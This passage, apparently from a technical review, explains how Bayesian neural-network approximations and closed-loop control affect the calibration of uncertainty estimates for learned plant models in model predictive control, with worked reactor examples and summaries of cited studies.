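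The integral has one dimension for each weight in the network. The small network in *Quantifying Out-of-Training Uncertainty of Neural-Network based Turbulence Closures* has 963 weights, so a grid with only two values per weight would have about 10²⁹⁰ points. The integral also has no closed form, because the output depends nonlinearly on the weights and so the posterior is not a standard distribution. The posterior's normalising constant, p(D), is itself an integral over all the weights.

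*Uncertainty quantification in mechanics* (2026) points out that only new measurements change the posterior, not new inputs. An unfamiliar state therefore widens the error bar only if the networks that are plausible under the posterior make different predictions there, as with the members of an ensemble.

### Five approximations and their cost inside an optimiser

An MPC optimiser evaluates the model at every step of the horizon for every candidate input sequence, and usually needs derivatives as well. A method that needs 50 passes through the network for one error bar multiplies that work by 50.

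| Method | What is random | What training produces | Work per model evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Markov chain Monte Carlo | All weights | S stored networks | S passes |
| Mean-field variational inference | All weights, independently | A mean and a variance for each weight | S passes with sampled weights |
| Monte Carlo dropout | Which units are active | One network | S passes with different units switched off |
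| Laplace approximation | All or some weights | One network and a curvature matrix | One pass, one gradient, one matrix product |
| Bayesian last layer | Weights of the output layer | One network and a small covariance matrix | One pass, one small matrix product |

Markov chain Monte Carlo samples a network's weights so that, in the long run, it visits each region of weight space in proportion to its posterior probability. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), a version that uses gradients to take long steps, is the reference for exact inference, but it is very slow. Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021), in *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*, needed several hours on eight graphics processors to run it on small image classifiers.

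Mean-field variational inference replaces the posterior with a simpler distribution q, in which every weight has its own Gaussian and no two weights are correlated. Training adjusts the means and variances to maximise

E_q[log p(D | w)] − KL(q ‖ p(w))

The first term rewards a good fit, and the second penalises q's distance from the prior, measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. Maximising this quantity is equivalent to minimising the KL divergence from q to the true posterior. The method stores two numbers per weight, whereas an ensemble stores M complete networks. *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025) notes that both need repeated passes to make a prediction.

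Monte Carlo dropout switches off units at random both during training and when the network makes predictions. In *Dropout MPC*, Syntakas and Vlachos (2024) used it to steer a simulated mobile robot with a network of 30 hidden units. At each control step they drew ten versions of the network, each with about 20% of its units off, and solved eleven separate optimisations, one with each version and one with the full network. The applied input gave a weight of 0.7 to the full network's solution and 0.3 to a weighted average of the others. The robot drove about as well as with ordinary neural MPC, and the method also provided the spread of the ten predicted next states. They did not test whether that spread matched the actual errors. The spread also depends on the dropout rate, which the engineer chooses.

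Such tests are rare in this field. *Integrating Bayesian methods with neural network–based model predictive control* (Karacelik, 2025) reviewed applications from boilers to an artificial pancreas and found scattered gains, inconsistent baselines and few analyses of reliability.

The Laplace approximation starts from an ordinary trained network. It computes a matrix H that describes how sharply the loss curves around the trained weights, then fits a Gaussian over the weights with covariance H⁻¹. The variance of a prediction is approximately gᵀH⁻¹g, where g is the prediction's gradient with respect to the weights. *Uncertainty in the era of machine learning for atomistic modeling* (2025) interprets this as a Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a new point lies from the data relative to their spread in each direction. For 963 weights, H has 927,369 entries, so engineers often restrict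 the calculation to part of the network. *CLAPS* (2025) and many others use only the output layer.

### The variance of a Bayesian last layer

A network's last hidden layer turns the state and input x into a vector of features φ(x), to which one adds a constant 1. The output layer combines them linearly:

y = φ(x)ᵀw + ε

Here w now means only the output weights, with prior variance σ_w², and ε is noise with variance σ_e². All earlier weights are fixed numbers. What remains is linear regression on learned features, which has an exact solution. Multiplying the prior by the likelihood gives an exponential with the exponent

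−½ [ Σ(y_i − φ(x_i)ᵀw)²/σ_e² + wᵀw/σ_w² ]

This is quadratic in w, so the posterior is Gaussian. Collecting the quadratic terms gives its inverse covariance. With Φ as the matrix whose rows are the training features,

Σ = (ΦᵀΦ/σ_e² + I/σ_w²)⁻¹

The prediction φ(x)ᵀw is a linear function of a Gaussian vector, so its variance is φ(x)ᵀΣφ(x). The noise is independent and adds its own variance:

σ²(x) = φ(x)ᵀ Σ φ(x) + σ_e²

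With 20 features and the constant, Σ is a 21 × 21 matrix, and the optimiser can use a smooth formula without sampling. This makes the method attractive for control, and *Multi-stage model predictive control for slug flow crystallizers using uncertainty-aware surrogate models* (2025) applies it to a crystallizer. *Variational Bayesian Last Layers* (Harrison, Willes and Snoek, 2024) shows how to learn the Gaussian over the output weights during training, with computation that grows only with the square of the layer's width.

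The weakness is also visible in the formula. The new state x enters only through φ(x), so if the features at a new state are close to those at an old one, the error bars are too. Suppose a reactor model has a single feature, tanh((T − 465)/5), and 100 training points centred on 465 K, with temperatures up to about 475 K. With a very wide prior, the variance of the prediction becomes

σ_e² · (1/100 + φ²/S)

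where φ is now the feature alone and S is the sum of its squares over the training data, say 50. For a noise of 0.5 K, the standard deviation without the noise is 0.085 K at 475 K and 0.086 K at the 480 K limit. It can never exceed 0.087 K, however hot the reactor gets, because the tanh function levels off at 1. With the noise included, the error bar is 0.51 K at both temperatures. Had the feature been the temperature itself, the standard deviation without noise would have grown by over a third between 475 and 480 K.

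*Distributional Gaussian Processes Layers for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) describes an extreme version, feature collapse, in which the features take only a small set of values and the network can no longer recognise new inputs. It is less clear how often this happens. *Deep Heteroskedastic Regression* (2026) found that a linear function of last-layer features predicted the size of the noise poorly. A small additional network using the same features recovered the lost performance fully on ten of 13 targets and partly on another, and only two targets showed signs of collapse. So the features usually contained the information, but in a form that a linear output layer can't use. *Is the Last Layer Sufficient for Uncertainty Quantification?* (2026) found that last-layer variance did grow with distance from the data in a toy classification test with one hidden layer, but the units in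 that test have no upper limit, unlike tanh units.

A Bayesian last layer also leaves out uncertainty in the earlier weights, because it fixes them. *Richer Bayesian Last Layers with Subsampled NTK Features* (Calvo-Ordoñez, Plenk and colleagues, 2026) adds features derived from the gradient with respect to all weights, and proves that the resulting variance is never smaller than that of the standard Bayesian last layer. *Exact Bayesian layers via characteristic functions* (2026) criticises the variational Bayesian last layer for forecasting uncertainty badly when data are sparse, and for allowing only Gaussian outputs, which can't represent skewed errors.

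Optimisers that exploit model errors may also be a problem for Bayesian neural networks. *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks* (2020) tested a last-layer Laplace approximation on an image classifier with adversarial images, which a search constructs to fool the model. The classifier's average confidence fell from 99.5% to 17.4% on adversarial images far from the data, but remained at 99.7% on the other adversarial images.

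### A measure of extrapolation and a correction

Fiedler and Lucia (2023), in *Improved uncertainty quantification for neural networks with Bayesian last layer*, developed a measure of how far a new point lies outside the training data. It tries to build the new features from the training features φ_i (without the constant), using coefficients ν_i that add up to 1 and a remainder e:

φ(x) = Σ ν_i φ_i + e

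The "affine cost" is the smallest possible value of

Σ ν_i² + γ‖e‖²

In the middle of m training points, equal coefficients of 1/m suffice, and the penalty is only 1/m. Further out, the combination needs large positive and negative coefficients, which increase the penalty. If no combination of the training features matches those of the new point, a remainder is left, and γ sets the penalty on it.

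Fiedler and Lucia proved that this cost equals the last-layer variance divided by the noise variance if γ equals α = σ_w²/σ_e². The error bar therefore measures extrapolation in the feature space, and α controls how fast it grows once the features leave the set that the training points can reach. Because no training point lies outside that set, the training data barely determine α, and the value that fits them best can be far too small outside it.

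Their correction is to train the network as usual and then choose α again to maximise the average log predictive density on separate validation data. This score is the negative log-likelihood with its sign reversed. They tested the correction on a function with one input and two noisy outputs, and compared it with a mean-field BNN.

| Model | Training data | Test data |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian last layer, α from training | 0.42 | −18.14 |
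| Bayesian last layer, α from validation | 0.41 | −1.83 |
| Last layer added after ordinary training, α from training | 0.29 | −19.20 |
| Last layer added after ordinary training, α from validation | 0.29 | −1.95 |
| Mean-field BNN | 0.00 | −2.30 |

The −18.14 could not have been predicted from the training score. The mean-field BNN scored worst on the training data but far better than the uncorrected last layers on the test data, so selecting a model by training score would have meant choosing the wrong one.

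The correction needs validation data from beyond the training features, which a cautiously run plant may not have. It also can't distinguish states that the features have merged. The tanh example already assumes a very wide prior (a very large α), and its error bar still does not grow past 0.087 K.

### What independent weights discard

Mean-field inference ignores correlations between weights. Suppose that two weights have equal posterior variances s² and a correlation of ρ. Minimising the KL divergence then gives each weight a variance of s²(1 − ρ²), which is its variance when the other weight is known. If the data determine the sum of the weights well but hardly constrain their difference, ρ is close to −1. For ρ = −0.99:

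| | True variance | Mean-field variance |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of the weights | 0.02 s² | 0.04 s² |
| Difference of the weights | 3.98 s² | 0.04 s² |

When the two inputs move together, as in the records, the prediction depends on the sum of the two weights, and the estimated variance is twice the true variance. When the inputs move in opposite directions, the estimated standard deviation is only a tenth of the true value. As with ensembles, rescaling the error bars to fit the recorded data would shrink them everywhere and make this dangerous underestimate worse. Feedback control can create such correlations because it makes the input depend on the state.

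A related failure occurs between clusters of data. In *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks*, Foong, Burt and colleagues (2019) studied networks with one hidden layer of rectified linear units, which output zero for negative inputs and the input itself otherwise. They proved that, on certain lines through the input space, the mean-field variance between two points can't exceed the sum of the variances at those points. With Monte Carlo dropout, if the inputs aren't dropped, the variance between the points can't exceed the larger of those two variances.

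Suppose a reactor model has temperature as its only input, centred so that 465 K becomes zero. The plant has run only at 455 K and 475 K, and the model's standard deviation is 0.2 K at both. Anywhere between them, the standard deviation can be at most √(0.04 + 0.04) = 0.28 K for a mean-field network and 0.2 K for a dropout network. A controller moving the plant from one temperature to the other would therefore get almost no warning that the model has no data in between.

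The output layer causes this. For given first-layer weights, the variance is a constant plus one term for each hidden unit, equal to the variance of its output weight times the unit's squared activation. Each term is bowl-shaped or flat as a function of the input, so the sum can't have a hump in the middle. Correlations between the output weights would add negative terms and make a hump possible, but a factorised distribution has no correlations.

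Foong and colleagues then compared the approximations with HMC on two clusters of points. Both HMC and the Gaussian process that an infinitely wide network converges to gave much larger uncertainty between the clusters than at the data. The mean-field and dropout networks were as confident between the clusters as at the data. This overconfidence therefore comes from the approximation, not the BNN itself.

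With two hidden layers, both approximations can in principle represent any continuous mean and variance, but training does not necessarily find the right ones. Foong and colleagues saw similar failures in deeper networks. Standard benchmarks can miss these failures. *'In-Between' Uncertainty in Bayesian Neural Networks* (2019) found that mean-field inference did well on a standard set of regression tasks but could fail catastrophically when test points lay in a gap between training points.

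### Errors that exact inference would also make

Exact inference would restore the correlations, but its error bars would still depend on the prior and the model class. *On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks* (D'Angelo and Henning, 2021) gives a minimal example in which the model class contains only two functions, g and h, which differ everywhere. A few points from a limited range can rule out h, leaving the model with no epistemic uncertainty even far outside that range. If the plant follows g up to 475 K and departs from it above, the model's predictions above 475 K will be wrong but show no epistemic uncertainty.

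Neural networks can represent far more functions, but the architecture and the prior still favour some over others. D'Angelo and Henning studied infinitely wide networks, which allow exact inference, and found that common architectures produced uncertainty that did not reflect where the data were. Finite networks sampled with HMC behaved the same way. A Gaussian process whose correlations decay with distance does become uncertain away from the data, and some unusual networks, such as those with cosine units, come close to this. But D'Angelo and Henning see a trade-off, because prior knowledge that helps a model generalise also reduces its uncertainty where it has no data.

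Normalising the inputs changes the prior in practice. If temperatures have a mean of 465 K and a standard deviation of 5 K, 480 K normalises to 3, and a prior that allows modest slopes allows only modest disagreement there. Normalisation also centres the data on zero, where the mean-field limit on variance between clusters applies. In *From Overfitting to Reliability*, Amirkhanian and Huber (2025) tested seven BNN approximations on six datasets, with and without normalisation, and measured the percentage change in negative log-likelihood after rescaling or shifting the test inputs.

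| Approximation | With normalisation | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Variational inference | 774% | 70% |
| Laplace | 234% | 172% |
| TAGI, which updates Gaussian weights by formula | 2,734% | 15,864% |
| Markov chain Monte Carlo | 9,628% | over 1,000,000% |

Removing normalisation helped some methods and badly hurt others, so it is not a general remedy. Measuring percentage change also makes models that are poor to begin with look better. Dropout's percentage change fell from over 1,000,000% to 2,366% without normalisation, yet its average negative log-likelihood was above a million.

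*Uncertainty Calibration in Bayesian Neural Networks via Distance-Aware Priors* (2022) more directly makes the distribution of the weights depend on how far the input is from the training data. One can add this correction after training. But if a network computes the distance, feature collapse can distort it, a problem the paper leaves open.

More data do not help if the model class excludes the true plant. *Inference in the presence of model-form uncertainties* (2026) fitted a straight line to 15, 50 and 250 noisy points from a sine curve. As points are added, the posterior concentrates around the best-fitting line, but the gap between that line and the curve remains. The uncertainty about the line shrinks roughly as the inverse square root of the number of points, so it falls by a factor of about four from 15 to 250 points.

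*Parameter uncertainties for imperfect surrogate models in the low-noise regime* (2024) analyses this problem for models with little noise and many more data points than parameters. Plant models can easily reach that regime. A plant that records its state every minute collects 525,600 points a year, or 546 for each weight of a 963-weight network. The paper proposes a posterior whose width does not shrink to zero, however much data arrives. A fitted noise term can also account for the misfit, but it captures only the average misfit over the recorded states, as with the variance outputs of ensemble members.

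Izmailov and colleagues found that nearly exact inference can make a BNN less accurate when inputs differ from the training data, a problem separate from overconfidence. On pixelated photographs, a BNN sampled with HMC classified 44% correctly, compared with 69% for a single ordinary network, although the BNN was more than five percentage points better on clean ones. The cause is inputs that never vary in the training data, or that always vary in a fixed linear relation. If the normalised feed temperature of a reactor is always zero in the records, the weights on that input have no effect on the fit, so their posterior is the same as their prior. Once the feed temperature changes, these randomly drawn weights disturb the prediction. Ordinary training drives them to zero, so the network ignores the feed temperature.

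The BNN's random weights at least widen the error bar, which is useful to a controller. Izmailov and colleagues repaired the accuracy with a prior that keeps weights small in directions the data don't cover. With that prior in a plant model, the controller would also get less warning when the plant moves in those directions.

### BNNs and ensembles outside the training range

*Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) compared four methods on a one-dimensional function: a mean-field BNN, a Gaussian process, a conformal method and an ensemble whose members repel each other. The methods' error bars looked similar inside the training range but different outside it.

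*Quantifying Out-of-Training Uncertainty of Neural-Network based Turbulence Closures* reports results for a smooth physical model with two inputs and three outputs. The researchers trained each method on one region of the input space and tested it on the whole space, then repeated the test with the complementary region. The miscalibration area is the area between the reliability curve and the diagonal, and it ranges from 0 (perfect) to 0.5 (the worst possible).

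| | 40-member ensemble | Variational BNN | Monte Carlo dropout | Exact Gaussian process |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error, trained on region 1 | 0.038 | 0.028 | 0.043 | 0.018 |
| Miscalibration area, region 1 | 0.138 | 0.111 | 0.485 | 0.363 |
| Error, trained on region 2 | 0.041 | 0.082 | 0.059 | 0.028 |
| Miscalibration area, region 2 | 0.116 | 0.127 | 0.439 | 0.289 |

The BNN beat the ensemble in one case and lost in the other. The researchers suspect it won because of a lucky starting point. Both models were overconfident outside the training region. The ensemble had the better negative log-likelihood in both cases, and when trained on region 2, its error bars matched the pattern of the errors more closely. The other methods' error bars mostly grew with distance from the data, but the largest errors were not at the most distant points.

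Neither Bayesian result carries over directly to the usual versions of these methods. The variational BNN used a full covariance matrix, with 464,166 distinct entries for 963 weights, so it kept the correlations that mean-field inference drops. The dropout rate was only 0.1%, so with 40 hidden units, about 96% of the passes would switch off none of them. This may explain much of the poor calibration.

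Other comparisons are just as mixed. *Bayesian Neural Networks versus deep ensembles for uncertainty quantification* (2025) compared two variational BNNs with a deep ensemble on models of the forces between atoms. The ensemble did better overall, and the BNNs' calibration deteriorated more when data were scarce, as they are near a plant's limits. The BNNs were also sensitive to their random starting point, so the paper recommends training them more than once. By contrast, *Humble your Overconfident Networks* (2025) refined trained networks by sampling from the posterior and outperformed deep ensembles on uncertainty tasks.

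Jordahn, Jensen and colleagues (2025), in *On Local Posterior Structure in Deep Ensembles*, built ensembles of BNNs. These did better than ordinary ensembles on data unlike the training data, but worse on data similar to it once the ensembles were large enough. An engineer who compared the two on recorded plant data would choose the ordinary ensemble, even if the controller later moved the plant to states where the ensemble of BNNs was better.

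## How the controller changes the distribution its model faces

Recorded plant data come from a collection policy, the controller or operating practice that ran the plant at the time. The learned model is then used by a different controller, the deployed policy. Error bars that were right under the collection policy can become wrong under the deployed policy for four reasons. First, the plant visits different states. Second, the controller applies different inputs in the same states. Third, the optimiser tends to select plans whose outcomes the model predicts to be better than they would be. Fourth, the controller responds to its own error bars, so changing them also changes the errors they have to cover.

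### A new policy visits different states

Mittal and Gupta (2026), in *Calibrated for Which Policy?*, write the change of policy as a product of two ratios. Let d(x) be the frequency of state x and π(u|x) the frequency with which a policy chooses input u in that state. If the plant still responds to each state and input as before, the combination of x and u becomes more frequent by the factor

[d_new(x)/d_old(x)] · [π_new(u|x)/π_old(u|x)]

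In the earlier reactor example, the share of time spent in the last few kelvin below the limit rose from 5% to 60%, a factor of 12. If the new controller also chooses weak cooling there three times as often, weak cooling near the limit becomes 36 times as frequent, and so do the model's errors under those conditions. When Mittal and Gupta changed only such frequencies in recorded robot movements, coverage of nominal 90% prediction sets fell to 55%. Multiplying the two ratios works only if the old policy sometimes chose the input in question. If the operators never cooled weakly near the limit, the ratio for weak cooling is undefined, and the records contain no errors to reweight.

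How far the states move depends on the control loop. Vittorio Lippi derives an approximation in *Learning Changes the World and Then What Was Learned has Changed*. A conventional controller keeps running, and a neural network with weights θ adds a correction to its input. Suppose the weights differ from their best values by a small error θ̃. In the steady state, the resulting displacement Δx has to reproduce itself from one step to the next:

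Δx ≈ ΦΔx + Λθ̃, and therefore Δx ≈ (I − Φ)⁻¹Λθ̃

Λθ̃ is how far the wrong weights move the next state in one step, and Φ is the part of a deviation that remains after one step with the loop closed. Suppose the wrong weights add 0.5 K per step in a reactor with one temperature. With Φ = 0.8, the plant settles 0.5/(1 − 0.8) = 2.5 K away from its intended temperature. With Φ = 0.95, it settles 10 K away, because the slower loop removes less of the deviation at each step.

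The result requires the loop to be stable for every fixed set of weights, which the conventional controller must ensure. It also requires the dynamics to be close to linear over the distance moved, and the weight error to affect the input in a way that the plant responds to. In MPC the network predicts the state and an optimiser computes the input, but the same algebra holds as long as the input varies smoothly with the weights. It fails when a small change in the weights makes the optimiser jump to a different plan. If MPC replaces the conventional controller entirely, stability must be proved separately.

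Lippi's own test went beyond these limits. The simulated plant was an oscillator,

x⁺ = 1.05x + 0.15x³ + u + w

where x⁺ is the next state and the noise w has a standard deviation of 0.025. The network learned from 150 samples in which x followed a sine wave with an amplitude of 0.3. The cubic term is then at most about 0.004, far below the noise, so the records contained almost no trace of it. When the oscillator had to follow a much larger wave with the network's weights frozen, it diverged in 64 of 100 runs. The formula predicts a bounded displacement, but that only describes the start of the process. Once the state reaches values where the cubic term matters, the linear approximation no longer holds. The 64% also combines two influences, because the larger wave would have taken the oscillator to new states under any controller. A change of setpoint does the same in a plant. Raising it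 by 3 K moves the plant by 3 K even if the model is perfect.

*Beyond Constant Parameters* (2025) reports a milder case on a real miniature racing car. The models learned from 36 minutes of manual driving by experts. A physical model with a neural correction had the lowest error on held-out manual drives, 0.0091, compared with 0.0123 for the paper's own method. But when MPC drove the car, the paper's method did better. The paper attributes this to inputs that differed from those of the human drivers. However, the neural correction also more than doubled the optimiser's solve time, from 10.6 to 23.7 ms, which may also have reduced the car's performance.

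### Feedback hides the effect of the input

A controller that reacts to the state makes the input nearly a copy of the state. The records then reveal how the plant behaves under that controller, but hardly what the input does on its own. Take a plant with one state,

x⁺ = ax + bu + w

with a = 0.87, b = 0.5 and independent noise w with a standard deviation of 0.1. The old controller applies u = −x + e, where e is a small variation, unrelated to x, with a standard deviation of 0.02. Engineers call such variation excitation. The state then has a standard deviation of 0.108 and the input one of √(0.108² + 0.02²) = 0.11.

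How well do 1,000 samples determine b? Only the part of the input that is independent of x helps to separate b from a. With a very wide prior, the exact posterior standard deviation of b is therefore

0.1/(√1000 × 0.02) = 0.158

Mean-field inference, which treats a and b as independent, gives

0.1/(√1000 × 0.11) = 0.029

As in the earlier example of two correlated weights, the smaller number is the uncertainty that would remain if someone knew a. Margossian and Saul (2023), in *The Shrinkage-Delinkage Trade-off*, prove this for Gaussian posteriors with any number of parameters. If Σ is the true covariance matrix, the mean-field variance of parameter i is 1/(Σ⁻¹)_ii, which never exceeds the true variance Σ_ii. For non-Gaussian posteriors, they found the same shrinkage on average, though not for every parameter.

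| Quantity | Exact standard deviation | Mean-field standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| a | 0.161 | 0.029 |
| b | 0.158 | 0.029 |
| a − b, which matters when u = −x | 0.029 | 0.041 |
| a + b, which matters when u = x | 0.318 | 0.041 |

The data determine a − b well, because that is the combination the old loop used, but they barely constrain changes that raise or lower a and b together. For example, a = 0.71 and b = 0.34 is only one posterior standard deviation from the truth. On new data from the old controller, this wrong model would have a root-mean-square error of 0.10005 instead of 0.10000, a difference that no practical test would detect.

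If a new controller holds the input constant at 0.1, the real plant settles at 0.5 × 0.1/(1 − 0.87) = 0.38, while the wrong model predicts 0.12. The model one standard deviation in the other direction, with a = 1.03 and b = 0.66, describes a plant that is unstable without control. Every model in this range predicts the records almost perfectly, so the records don't determine whether the plant is stable on its own. The exact posterior's standard deviation grows elevenfold between u = −x and u = x, which is a warning of the problem, but the mean-field posterior gives the same error bar in both cases.

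*A Mean Field Approach to Empirical Bayes Estimation in High-dimensional Linear Regression* (2023) derives conditions under which mean-field variances are correct, and attributes the underestimates in earlier work to violations of those conditions. The typical violation is strong correlation between regressors, which feedback produces.

Doubling the excitation e halves the uncertainty about b, while getting the same reduction from more data would take four times as many samples. Without excitation, no amount of data could separate b from a. *Estimating Closed-Loop Multiple-Input Single-Output Dynamic Systems using Gaussian Processes* (2026) makes the same point for a more general estimator, whose uncertainty doesn't vanish in directions the data contain no information about, even as the noise goes to zero. For this reason, *Neural Closed-Loop Identification of Nonlinear Systems with Stability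 and Generalization Guarantees* (2026) adds excitation drawn from a distribution that the engineer designs.

Feedback can also bias the estimate. In the example above it does not, because the noise is unrelated to the current state and input. Bias appears when a disturbance that is missing from the records influences both the next state and the recorded state or input. Suppose operators can see a feed disturbance v that nobody logs, and counteract it:

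u = −x − v + e, while x⁺ = 0.87x + 0.5u + v + w

Let v and e both have a standard deviation of 0.02, with a new, independent v at every step. Whenever the disturbance pushes the state up, the operators push the input down, and the two effects partly cancel. A regression on x and u then estimates

b̂ = 0.5 − 0.0004/(0.0004 + 0.0004) = 0

In the fitted model, the input has no effect. If v varied more than e, the estimated effect would have the wrong sign. More data only narrow the posterior around the wrong value.

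If the engineer recorded the excitation, it can be used to remove the bias. *Finite-Time Markov-Parameter Identification of LTI Systems Using Non-Causal FIR Models* (2026) uses the known excitation as an instrument, a variable that affects the input but is unrelated to the disturbances. Here, dividing the covariance of e with the next state by its covariance with the input gives 0.0002/0.0004 = 0.5, the correct value. But an unbiased model can still be wrong in new states. Lippi also tried an identification method that removes the bias, and the oscillator's amplitude was still wrong by 48% once the model was frozen and the larger wave began.

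### Many visits to the limit, but only one kind of input

Past inputs often varied least near a plant's limits. If operators always cool hard when a reactor approaches 480 K, the records may contain hundreds of hours near that limit but none with gentle cooling. A test that checks only whether the state is familiar would then pass even if the controller chose gentle cooling there.

Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity Shaping for Latent Modeling*, trained a dynamics model only on collision-free drives of a simulated vehicle that moves at constant speed and steers around an obstacle. The drives covered the area next to the obstacle densely, but the steering there hardly varied because any other steering would have caused a collision. In the simulation, a given steering command turns the vehicle equally fast everywhere. The model underestimated this effect near the obstacle, and the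 error grew as the steering departed further from the recorded commands.

The usual warnings then fail, because the predictions for unfamiliar inputs resemble those for familiar inputs. Yu and colleagues formalise this with bounds on two slopes. Suppose the true next state moves by at least m per unit change in the input, and the predicted state by at most L, with L smaller than m. The error then grows by at least m − L per unit. For example, a reactor might heat by 1 K for each unit of cooling removed, while the model predicts 0.2 K. Removing five units then produces an error of at least 4 K, minus any initial model error, but the prediction moves by only 1 K and still looks ordinary.

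In the simulation, the average distance from the predicted state to the nearest recorded states stayed below the alarm threshold for every steering change tested. Ensemble disagreement did better on average, but at individual states it sometimes fell as the steering moved further from the data, because the ensemble members shared the same underestimate.

### The optimiser selects favourable errors

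Even if all the states and inputs resembled the training data, choosing among plans would still disrupt calibration. Suppose an optimiser compares ten cooling plans that would all lead to the same peak temperature. The model's errors in predicting the peak are Gaussian and independent across plans, with a standard deviation of 1 K. The model is perfectly calibrated, so adding 1.645 K to any one prediction gives an upper bound that holds with 95% probability.

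The optimiser picks the plan with the lowest predicted peak, which is the one with the most favourable error. Its bound fails if even one of the ten errors is below −1.645 K, because the lowest one then is too. The probability of that is

1 − 0.95¹⁰ = 0.40

On average, the prediction for the chosen plan is 1.54 K too low. To restore 95% coverage for that plan, the controller would have to add 2.57 K to the prediction instead of 1.645 K. With a hundred plans, it would have to add 3.28 K.

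Independent errors are the worst case in this comparison. Similar plans pass through similar states, so the model tends to make similar errors on them. If every pair of errors has a correlation of 0.9, the failure probability falls to about 12%, and if all ten plans share the same error, it returns to 5%. Choosing between very different plans is therefore riskier than choosing between small variations of one plan.

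Unequal errors make the selection worse. Suppose nine plans stay in familiar states with an error of 0.5 K, the tenth crosses unfamiliar states with an error of 3 K, and all ten have the same true peak. An optimiser that ignores the error bars picks the unfamiliar plan about 40% of the time instead of 10%, and when it does, the prediction is nearly 3 K too low on average. Choosing that plan also moves the plant towards states that the records do not cover.

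Decision analysts call the general effect the optimizer's curse. *SAFER* (2026), which studies planning for automated driving, states as a proposition that a model that is unbiased for every candidate still overestimates the value of the candidate it ranks highest, by at least the expected loss from choosing wrongly. *SAFER* also bounds that loss by the sum of the sizes of the model's errors at the chosen plan and at the truly best plan, because the chosen plan can rank first only if the two errors together offset the true difference in value. In the example with ten equal plans, this loss is zero, yet the temperature bound fails in 40% of cases, so good performance on the objective is weak evidence that the safety margins hold.

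Low average error doesn't protect against exploitation either. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) proves that an accurate model can still rank policies in the wrong order. *Goodhart in the Planner* (2026) tested harder search on simulated robots, using learned scores of how good a movement is. More search lowered the true result on every task except one. It helped on that task even though most states lay outside the data, so unfamiliar states don't always lead to exploitation. When a perfect score replaced the learned one, more search preserved or improved the result on every task except one, so the search itself was rarely the problem.

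The type of optimiser also appears to matter little. *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026) compared predicted with received rewards for several planners, because a planner that follows gradients might find the model's errors more efficiently than one that samples plans at random. All were too optimistic by similar amounts, 2.05 to 2.19 for plans of ten steps and 2.41 to 2.56 for plans of 30. Part of this optimism came from how the researchers trained the reward estimate. Every planner in the comparison selects its plans, so the comparison cannot measure how much optimism selection adds.

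### Error bars change the data that they describe

Wider error bars make the controller keep the plant further from its limit. The model may be more accurate there, in which case narrower error bars would have been enough. Suppose a reactor has a temperature limit of 480 K, and the controller runs it m kelvin below that to allow for model error. Suppose also that the 95% quantile of the model's error is 1 K at 470 K and rises by 0.3 K for every kelvin above that.

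The records come from operation at 472 K, where the quantile is 1.6 K. With a margin of 1.6 K, the plant runs at 478.4 K, where the quantile is 3.5 K. If the errors are Gaussian, about 23% of them now exceed the margin instead of 5%. Recalibrating there gives a margin of 3.5 K, which lowers the plant to 476.5 K, where 2.9 K would be enough. Further rounds converge to a margin of 3.1 K, which equals the quantile at the temperature where the plant then runs.

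Repeated recalibration may not converge. If the quantile rises by 1.5 K for each kelvin of operating temperature, the correct margin is 6.4 K, but recalibrating repeatedly from 472 K produces margins of 4, 10, 1 and 14.5 K. Setting each margin to the mean of the previous margin and the newly calibrated one gives 4, 7, 6.3 and 6.4 K.

Binny and Dixit (2025), in *Who Moved My Distribution?*, formulate this circle for vehicles that avoid each other. A neural network predicts where the other vehicles will go, and MPC keeps a margin q from the predicted positions. Let CP(D) be the margin that conformal prediction computes from trajectories with distribution D, and F(q) the distribution of trajectories when the controller runs with margin q. One round of calibration and operation turns D into

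T(D) = F(CP(D))

A fixed point is a distribution D\* with T(D\*) = D\*. The margin calibrated on D\* produces D\* again, so the calibration remains valid. Let L_CP be the most that the margin can change per unit of change in the distribution, and L_MPC the most that the distribution can change per unit of change in the margin. If L_MPC · L_CP < 1, every round brings any two distributions closer together, so there is exactly one fixed point and repeated rounds approach it. In the reactor example, the two slopes of 0.3 and 1.5 correspond to this product. Binny and Dixit also smooth the margin between rounds.

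In the researchers' simulations, calibrating only once made the predicted regions too large in one case and too small in another. With two vehicles, 0.3% of positions fell outside the regions, against a target of 15%, and the margins were so wide that the vehicles sometimes blocked each other. With three vehicles that all used calibrated margins, 40% fell outside, against a target of 10%. Repeated calibration in the three-vehicle case met its stopping rule after four rounds, but the margins began to change again when the researchers continued, which indicates an unstable fixed point.

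The shift in these simulations comes from other agents that react to the controller. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2025) describes the same problem in predicting pedestrians. The car's safety radius depends on how people walk, and people walk differently when the car plans with a different radius. A reactor's response to a given temperature and cooling input is the same whatever margin the controller uses. The problem is still circular, because the margin determines where the reactor runs and the model's error depends on where it runs. But errors recorded at 476 K under an earlier margin still apply at 476 K with the same input, whereas pedestrians may never again respond as they did to an earlier controller. The recorded errors stop applying if operation alters the reactor itself, for example if running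 hot ages a catalyst.

Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates*, study a single plant with no other agents. They seek a margin r\* that equals the (1 − α)-quantile of the model errors that occur when the controller uses r\*, where α is the allowed failure rate. In one of their examples, a calibrated margin makes a safe system unsafe. The state x must not become negative. In the model, x changes at the rate u, but the true rate is −(1 + x)u, so the model has the wrong sign for the input's effect.

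The system starts with x between 0 and 1, and the calibration data come from a constant input of −0.3, under which x rises and stays safe. The calibrated 90% margin is 1.34. The controller then corrects the input just enough that the model predicts x will stay positive with that margin, which requires a positive input of at least 0.84 for every x between 0 and 1. That input actually drives x down, and every trajectory leaves the safe region. Without the margin, the same controller would never have applied a positive input, and x would have stayed safe. Getting the sign of the input's effect wrong is an extreme error, but the example with the unlogged feed disturbance shows how ordinary records can produce it.

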